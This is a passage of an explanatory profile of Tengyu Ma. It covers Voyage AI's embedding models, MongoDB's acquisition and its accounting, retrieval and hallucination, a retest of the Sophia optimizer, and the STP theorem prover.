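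Whether two texts match depends on the field. A general model may place two contract clauses close together because they share most of their words, although a lawyer would see that they have opposite effects. Voyage therefore trained its general model further on particular fields. It released models for code in January 2024, law in April and finance in June. Ma said Voyage had trained the code model on two trillion additional tokens and the legal model on one trillion.

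Ma argued for specialized models on the grounds of speed. Customers wanted results within a second, and some within 50 milliseconds, which he thought ruled out embedding models with more than 10 billion parameters. A model within that limit can't be excellent at everything, he reasoned, so it makes sense to specialize it in the customer's field. He said this improved results by 15% to 20% for code and 5% to 15% for law, where the general model was already more accurate. Further training on a company's own documents added another 10% to 20%. These are Ma's own figures, given in conversation, and he said the gains shrink as the starting accuracy rises.

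### Shorter and coarser vectors

Long vectors take up a lot of storage and are slow to search. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes each occupies 4,096 bytes, so storing one for each of 100 million passages takes about 410 gigabytes. Voyage used two methods to reduce this storage in voyage-3-large, its main model of January 2025, according to Plushcap's *voyage-3-large*.

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, produces vectors that still work when shortened. An ordinary embedding spreads information over all its numbers, so keeping only the first quarter could ruin it. Matryoshka training computes the loss several times, for example on the first 256 numbers, the first 512 and all 1,024, and adds up the results. This trains the model to put the most important information first. A customer can then keep 256 numbers and discard the rest without running the model again.

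Quantization stores each number less precisely. Numbers between −1 and 1, for example, can be multiplied by 127 and rounded to the nearest whole number, which fits in a single byte. The passages (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) become (102, 76) and (76, 102). Against the question (1, 0), they now score 102 and 76, so their order is the same, but two passages with nearly equal scores could change places. Quantization-aware training reduces such errors by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns vectors that are less affected by it. In an example from LlamaIndex, another toolkit for building on language models, voyage-3-large turns a short greeting into 1,024 whole numbers, starting with −37, 41, 5, −1 and 10.

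With both methods, each vector shrinks to 256 one-byte numbers, a sixteenth of its original size. The 100 million passages then need about 26 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server. This loses some accuracy, which a customer can partly recover by retrieving more candidates and reranking them.

### Benchmark claims

Voyage regularly announced that its models beat those of OpenAI and Cohere, another seller of embedding models and rerankers. The claim for its first model appears in Plushcap's *Excited to Announce Voyage Embeddings!*, and the later ones come from SiliconANGLE and Plushcap:

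| Date | Model | Voyage's claim |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | voyage-01 | More accurate than OpenAI's models on a public benchmark and nine industry datasets |
| Fall 2024 | voyage-3 | 7.55% better retrieval than OpenAI's main model, at less than half the price |
| Fall 2024 | A new reranker | 7.14% better than a comparable Cohere model |
| January 2025 | voyage-3-large | 9.74% better than OpenAI's and 20.71% better than Cohere's, over 100 datasets |

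Voyage produced these numbers itself and chose many of the datasets, so they are best read as a seller's claims. The public Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a somewhat better test because others can repeat it. Voyage announced in May 2024 that it ranked first on MTEB. In the sale announcement, MongoDB (2025) said Voyage's models were the highest-rated "zero-shot" models in the community around Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zero-shot here means that the developers had not trained the models on the benchmark's own data. Training on that data can inflate scores.

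Customers' choices are also evidence. Snowflake had a reason to praise Voyage, having invested in it, but it also had a competing model. Ma advised customers to run their own tests. He suggested measuring how often the system finds relevant documents, then grading the final answers, then swapping in other models to see which part is limiting the results.

### The sale to MongoDB

When Voyage was about a year old, Databricks and Snowflake each talked to its leaders about buying it, The Information reported. The eventual buyer was MongoDB, a New York company whose database stores records as flexible documents instead of rows in fixed tables. The deal closed on February 17, 2025, and MongoDB announced it on February 24.

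Goodwin describes the deal as a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer creates a subsidiary that merges into the target and disappears. The target survives as a wholly owned subsidiary of the buyer, which usually lets it keep its existing contracts.

MongoDB put the price at $220 million in cash and stock, according to Bloomberg Law's *MongoDB Buys Voyage AI for $220 Million to Bolster AI Search* (2025). The quarterly report that MongoDB filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the period to July 31, 2025 gives a more detailed account:

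| Part of the deal | Value |
|---|---|
| Cash | $19.5 million |
| 484,169 MongoDB shares | $141.4 million |
| *Purchase price in the accounts* | *$160.9 million* |
| Stock for employees, conditional on staying | $72.5 million |
| *Total* | *$233.4 million* |

Some Voyage employees received the conditional stock in exchange for part of their Voyage shares, so to them it was part of the price. They earn it over an average of 2.7 years and forfeit any unearned stock if they leave. MongoDB therefore records it as pay, which is why the official purchase price is much lower than $220 million.

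The remaining gap, between $220 million and $233.4 million, may come from the share price. The filing values the shares at $292.05 each, the opening price on the first trading day after the deal closed. At about $274 a share, the total would be $220 million. MongoDB may instead have subtracted the $17.4 million in cash that Voyage still held, which would give $216 million.

MongoDB acquired that cash with the company, so it spent about $2 million in net cash, before fees. It paid almost entirely in shares and announced a $200 million buyback to offset the dilution.

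In its preliminary accounts, MongoDB valued Voyage's technology at $24 million, with a useful life of two years. It recorded another $120 million as goodwill, which it attributed to Voyage's workforce and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses. Voyage's revenue from the closing to the end of July was too small to report separately. MongoDB was thus paying mainly for a team that could keep building new models, and the conditional stock gave that team a reason to stay.

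MongoDB wanted to make retrieval part of the database. Developers typically kept their ordinary data in one system and their vectors in another, and called an outside company's embedding model to connect them. MongoDB's *Redefining the Database for AI* described a plan for its cloud database to create embeddings automatically and later to add reranking. MongoDB also planned to keep selling Voyage's models separately, including to customers of rival databases. Another database company, DataStax, had already announced a product combining embedding and retrieval in June 2024.

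For Ma, the sale offered a larger audience and closer integration with the data that companies use every day. According to Plushcap's *Stronger Together*, Voyage gave similar reasons in its announcement and praised MongoDB's leaders for their commitment to the plan.

### Retrieval and hallucination

Both companies also presented the deal as a remedy for hallucination, in which a language model states false things as if they were true. MongoDB's post called hallucinations "a direct consequence of poor or imprecise retrieval". Ma made a more limited claim in VentureBeat's *AI still has a hallucination problem*, saying that the language model has to guess when the system retrieves nothing relevant. In the same article, MongoDB's product chief, Sahir Azam, spoke of raising accuracy from 30% or 60% in some applications to well over 90%, but declined to give an example of a customer whose system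 had failed.

Voyage had tested part of this in 2023 and described the test in *Embeddings Drive the Quality of RAG*, a post it wrote for the blog of its customer LangChain. The test used 6,522 documents and 50 questions about LangChain's software, each with a reference answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote all the responses, and only the embedding model changed. GPT-4 then graded each response from 1 to 10 by its similarity to the reference answer.

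To score retrieval, Voyage's team picked out the best documents for each question by hand and used a standard measure, NDCG@10. The score is based on the first ten results and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. If only one document is relevant, a system gets 100 for placing it first, 63 for second and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten.

| Embedding model | Retrieval (out of 100) | Responses (out of 10) |
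|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 45.81 | 4.34 |
| voyage-01 | 47.55 | 5.08 |
| voyage-01 tuned on LangChain's documents | 52.40 | 6.25 |

One question was how to connect LangChain to a model running on vLLM, a program for hosting language models. The general Voyage model didn't find a relevant page, and GPT-4 made up an answer. The tuned model, whose training data included the term, found the right page, and GPT-4 answered correctly.

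Because everything else stayed the same, the test is good evidence that better retrieval can improve answers. It is weaker evidence of how much, because it covered only 50 questions and three embedding models, and a seller ran it. It also didn't measure hallucination directly, since true but incomplete answers also lost points. Even the best system averaged only 6.25.

MongoDB's statement goes too far in any case, because a language model that is given no useful documents can respond "I don't know" instead of making something up. Ma mentioned on the podcast that developers can instruct it to do so when the retrieved documents contain no answer. A hallucination of this kind therefore requires both retrieval and the language model to fail.

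Finding the right document doesn't rule out errors either. The model may overlook an exception in the text or fill a gap with something it learned in training. The document may be out of date. Some questions need facts from several documents, and a system that finds only some of them can produce a confident but wrong answer.

Suppose a system finds the right document for 80% of questions, and the language model answers correctly 90% of the time with that document and never without it. The system then answers 72% of questions correctly. Raising retrieval to 95% would increase this to 85.5%, but even perfect retrieval would increase it only to 90%. To exceed 90%, as Azam hoped, the language model would have to make fewer mistakes when it has the right document.

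## MongoDB, recent research and public positions, 2025 to 2026

Ma became MongoDB's chief AI scientist in February 2025 and stepped down as Voyage's chief executive the next month, according to The Org. AI Engineer describes his work as building systems that find relevant information in a company's private documents. MongoDB lists Pablo Stern-Plaza, one of its chief product officers, as the head of its AI products, including search and Voyage.

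Ma has kept his Stanford post. His Stanford page lists him as an assistant professor, the same rank as when he joined in 2018. His X profile does too, and it must have been written after the sale because it also mentions his MongoDB job.

MongoDB has changed chief executives twice since it bought Voyage. Dev Ittycheria, who led the company at the time, retired in November 2025. His successor, Chirantan Desai, left for Meta on September 28, 2026, and Ittycheria returned as interim chief executive. Whiting (2026), in *MongoDB CEO Desai Leaves For New Position At Meta*, reported that the shares fell about 21% that morning, to around $325. That was still above the $292.05 per share at which MongoDB had valued the stock it used to buy Voyage.

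### Voyage's models since the sale

One new kind of Voyage model reduces the loss of context in short passages. An ordinary embedding model gives the clause "The fee doubles after the first year" the same vector in every contract that contains it, so a search for one customer's fees may return another's. The new model produces contextualized embeddings, in which each passage still has its own vector but that vector also reflects the surrounding document. According to AI Engineer, a later version splits documents automatically and accepts longer ones.

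Voyage's multimodal models can embed a screenshot of a slide or a PDF page without first extracting the text, which preserves the layout of tables and charts. The latest, voyage-multimodal-3.5, also handles video. MongoDB released it in January 2026 together with the Voyage 4 family and a preview of automatic embedding in its database, according to Rallies' *MongoDB Launches Voyage 4 Embeddings*. MongoDB, which sells the models, claimed that Voyage 4 was more accurate and cheaper than Google's Gemini embeddings.

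The main novelty in Voyage 4 is that its models share one embedding space. Normally, vectors from different models can't be compared, even if both models are good. In the earlier example, the question was at (1, 0) and the passages were at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A second model might rotate everything by a quarter turn, putting the question at (0, 1) and the passages at (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Within that model the scores are still 0.8 and 0.6. But comparing the second model's question with the first model's passages gives scores of 0.6 and 0.8, which puts the wrong passage first.

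With a shared space, a developer can embed the documents with a large model and the questions with a small one. This makes sense because the system embeds each document once, in advance, but embeds every question while a user waits. AI Engineer notes that the developer can also change the question model later without embedding the documents again. The family includes a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network on each input to save computation, and a model with open weights that developers can run on their own machines.

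MongoDB had more than 63,900 customers for its cloud database in January 2026, so the sale gave Voyage's models many more potential users. MongoDB (2026) announced more retrieval features at an event in Bengaluru in June.

### The case for retrieval

In a 2025 talk at AI Engineer, Ma presented retrieval as essential infrastructure for companies' AI systems rather than a stopgap until language models improve. The two main alternatives are putting all of a company's documents in the prompt and training the language model further on them (fine-tuning).

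According to AI Engineer's summary, Ma objects to fine-tuning because it complicates data deletion and access control. If a customer asks a company to erase its contract, a company using retrieval can delete the document and its vectors, and later answers can no longer draw on it. A fine-tuned model stores the contract in the same parameters as everything else it has learned, so the reliable way to remove it is to train again without it. Similarly, a search system can skip the salary files when a junior employee asks a question, but a model trained on those files may reveal them to anyone.

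This is a strong argument against using fine-tuning to store facts, but a weaker one against using it to teach a skill or style, which retrieval doesn't replace. Voyage itself tunes embedding models on customers' documents. This also raises the deletion problem, but in a milder form because embedding models produce vectors rather than text.

The argument about control doesn't count against long prompts either, because software can leave out deleted or forbidden documents before it fills the prompt. Ma's argument here is cost, as it was in the 2024 podcast interview. With a million tokens of documents and five retrieved passages of 500 tokens each, the language model has to read 400 times as much without retrieval. That cost is hard to justify for a large collection but may not matter for a small one, and including everything removes the risk of fetching the wrong passage. Some questions also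 depend on the whole collection. For example, the ten closest passages can't show how many of a company's contracts lack a termination clause.

Language models that work as agents pose a more awkward challenge for Voyage. They can run a keyword search, open some files and search again with better terms. This is still retrieval, so it fits Ma's view that retrieval will last, but it doesn't necessarily require an embedding model.

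Ma also predicts that better retrieval models will automate much of what developers now do by hand, such as splitting documents and adding context to passages. Automatic splitting is a step in that direction. He has a commercial interest in both predictions, because MongoDB sells the models and the database and bought Voyage mostly with its own shares.

These positions concern engineering and cost. Ma's papers on safe reinforcement learning are about robots and simple machines, and are not evidence of his views on AI regulation or the wider risks of AI.

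### Sophia

In May 2023, a few months before Voyage launched, Ma's Stanford group announced a new optimizer for pretraining language models faster. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters. Ma wrote on X that the new one "could cut your costs from $2M to $1M (if scaling laws hold)".

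The standard optimizers were Adam and its variant AdamW. For each parameter, they keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and divide it by the typical size of those gradients. As a result, all parameters move by roughly the same amount at each step. This is inefficient when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others.

For the loss 50a² + ½b² at a = b = 1, the slope is 100 in the a direction and 1 in the b direction. The curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is also 100 and 1. Plain gradient descent must keep its step size below 0.02, or a will overshoot by more each time. With a step size of 0.01, a reaches zero in one step, but b only falls to 0.99 and needs about 69 steps to halve. Dividing each slope by its curvature gives 1 in both directions, so a single full step reaches the minimum.

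This is Newton's method, whose serious flaw on non-convex losses is that it can move toward a saddle point. In the matrix example from Ma's thesis work, the loss near one saddle point was 4 − 2t² + t⁴, with the saddle at t = 0. At t = 0.1, the slope is −0.396 and the curvature is −3.88. Newton's method subtracts their ratio, about 0.102, from t and lands at −0.002, almost exactly on the saddle point.

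Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sophia*, kept the division by curvature but limited the damage it can do. Apart from a small shrinkage of all parameters, the rule for each parameter θ is

θ ← θ − η · clip(m / max(γh, ε), 1).

Here η is the step size, m is the momentum and h is a running estimate of the curvature. The constant γ controls how often clipping occurs, and ε is a tiny positive number. Clipping turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below −1 into −1, so this update never moves a parameter by more than η. Where the curvature is negative, as in the saddle example, the denominator becomes ε and the ratio becomes very large, so clipping limits it and the parameter moves downhill by η.

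Computing all the curvatures exactly would take far too much computation, so Sophia estimates them once every 10 steps, using part of the current batch of text. In one version, the algorithm picks a random direction, measures how the gradient changes along it and multiplies the result by that direction, entry by entry. On average, this gives the curvature for each parameter. The other version, Sophia-G, replaces the real next words in the text with words drawn from the model's own predictions, computes a gradient and squares it. With either version, the average step takes about 5% longer than with AdamW.

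Liu and colleagues called Sophia "twice as fast" as AdamW if it reached at least as low a loss in half the steps, with each run completing its own schedule. They mainly compared 200,000 steps of Sophia with 400,000 of AdamW, and 100,000 with 200,000. Because a Sophia step took nearly the same computation and time as an AdamW step, they also reported halving the total computation and time.

They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on one collection of web text and two larger GPT-NeoX models on another dataset, the Pile. After equal numbers of steps, the losses on text held back from training were:

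| Model | AdamW | Sophia-G | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | 2.921 | 2.875 | 0.046 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 2.691 | 2.627 | 0.064 |
| GPT-2, 770 million | 2.613 | 2.524 | 0.089 |
| GPT-NeoX, 1.5 billion | 2.250 | 2.218 | 0.032 |
| GPT-NeoX, 6.6 billion | 1.992 | 1.969 | 0.023 |

Liu and colleagues estimated that even an improvement of 0.05 was equivalent to doubling the number of steps. They also argued that Sophia's advantage grows with model size. It did grow among the GPT-2 models, but the gaps were smaller for the two largest models tested.

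An early outside test of Sophia was less favorable. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour, Key and colleagues tried it on BERT and T5, two older types of language model. Their first attempts had numerical failures, and they had to change the number format for BERT. They found that AdamW remained competitive when properly tuned.

### The retest

Two years later Ma helped test the claim again. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, including Sophia. Three of its four authors, David Hall, Percy Liang and Ma, had also worked on the original Sophia paper.

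The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Training text ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, though a few runs used 16 times the Chinchilla amount. The largest model trained on up to 193 billion tokens.

Wen and colleagues spent most of their effort tuning each optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate (the step size) and the batch size. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. They did this for each optimizer in six combinations of model size and data. In six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale. For the largest model, they predicted the best settings from a formula fitted to the smaller ones. A full search with AdamW at that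 size confirmed that the prediction was close.

They measured each rival optimizer's speedup by fitting a curve to AdamW's results and using it to estimate how much text AdamW would need to reach the same final loss. If a rival used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup was 1.3.

No optimizer came close to a twofold speedup over AdamW. The best speedup was about 1.4 times on the smallest model, about 1.3 on the next two and only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size the gain no longer showed up in the average score over ten benchmarks, which was 67.15% for AdamW and 66.98% for Muon, one of its strongest rivals. From fitted curves, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data, though they trained nothing that large.

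The fastest optimizers were all matrix-based. They transform the gradient of a whole table of a neural network's parameters at once, while AdamW and Sophia rescale each number separately.

Sophia gave no significant speedup over AdamW on models below half a billion parameters, which contradicts the original result at 125 and 355 million parameters. The new experiments did not test Sophia on larger models, but the other optimizers' gains shrank as models grew, so there is little reason to expect Sophia to be twice as fast as AdamW at those sizes.

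Many earlier claims of large speedups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Researchers often borrowed its settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a much larger model. On a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer could appear to double the speed just by having better settings. Giving every optimizer the same settings was also unfair, because the best value for weight decay, the shrinkage applied to parameters at each step, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

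Other researchers had compared optimizers partway through training, when the ranking can still change. In another paper, which dblp lists under ICLR 2025, Wen, Ma and others describe the loss as a river valley, which helps explain why. Large steps bounce the model between the valley walls as it travels downstream, so its true progress becomes visible only when the steps shrink near the end of training and it settles to the bottom.

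The Sophia group had avoided both mistakes by tuning AdamW's learning rate and comparing completed runs. But according to Wen and colleagues, the group's software didn't fully shuffle the training text. This made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would have been with properly shuffled text, so careful tuning still produced a weak baseline. This kind of error is hard to spot from a paper because the tuning procedure itself was sound.

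The retest, which Ma co-authored, is strong evidence against the claim that Sophia halves the compute needed for pretraining. It doesn't settle which optimizer is best. A benchmark by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi from the same month ranked Muon lower, a difference Wen and colleagues attribute largely to smaller batches.

### Teaching a model to pose its own theorems

Ma's other main project of 2025 was STP, the Self-play Theorem Prover, with his doctoral student Kefan Dong. It trains a language model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The model can be trained on its own proofs because the checker rejects any that are wrong.

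In expert iteration, the usual method, a model attempts many proofs of each theorem in a fixed list and is trained on the correct ones. Progress stalls once only hard theorems are left. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 64 attempts produce a proof less than 1% of the time, and the model learns almost nothing from failed attempts.

STP adds a supply of problems at the right level by having one model play two roles:

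1. As the conjecturer, the model reads a known theorem and proposes a related new statement.
2. As the prover, it attempts to prove both the new statements and the original list.
3. Lean checks the attempts.
4. The prover trains on the correct proofs.
5. The conjecturer trains on statements that the prover could only just prove, after a filter has removed clumsy ones.

As the prover improves, statements it could once barely prove become easy, so the conjecturer has to generate harder ones. *Bourbaki* (2025) contrasts this with Goedel-Prover, which gets more training material by translating existing problems into formal language.

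*LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists two weaknesses of STP: the conjectures tend to cluster on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and training can become unstable because the data keep changing. A conjecturer can also make a statement harder just by making it more complicated, which doesn't necessarily make it a better problem.

Chen and Li (2026) analyzed this problem mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. Zhiyuan Li is Ma's former postdoc, and Stanford University lists a Thomas Chen among Ma's doctoral students. The paper models all theorems as points in a network, with two linked if any prover of the kind under study would have nearly the same chance of proving either. The conjecturer explores by moving along the links. If every finite group of theorems has enough links leading out of it, and the prover learns reliably from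 what it trains on, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially. Growth of 10% a round, for example, would multiply that number by more than 100 in 50 rounds.

But those theorems could all be long sums, so Chen and Li also count the theorems within a few links of something the prover knows. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems are spread over two clusters is better placed to learn more than the one whose theorems are all in one. Their improved conjecturer favors statements that lead to different parts of the network. It finds them using embeddings trained with a contrastive learning method that HaoChen, Wei, Ma and Adrien Gaidon had analyzed years earlier. So far this is theory, and the growth result depends on real mathematics being as well connected as the network in the proof.

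STP came early in a field that has moved very quickly. By June 2026, Chen and Li could point to AI systems that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Ma won silver, and to others that helped with open research problems.
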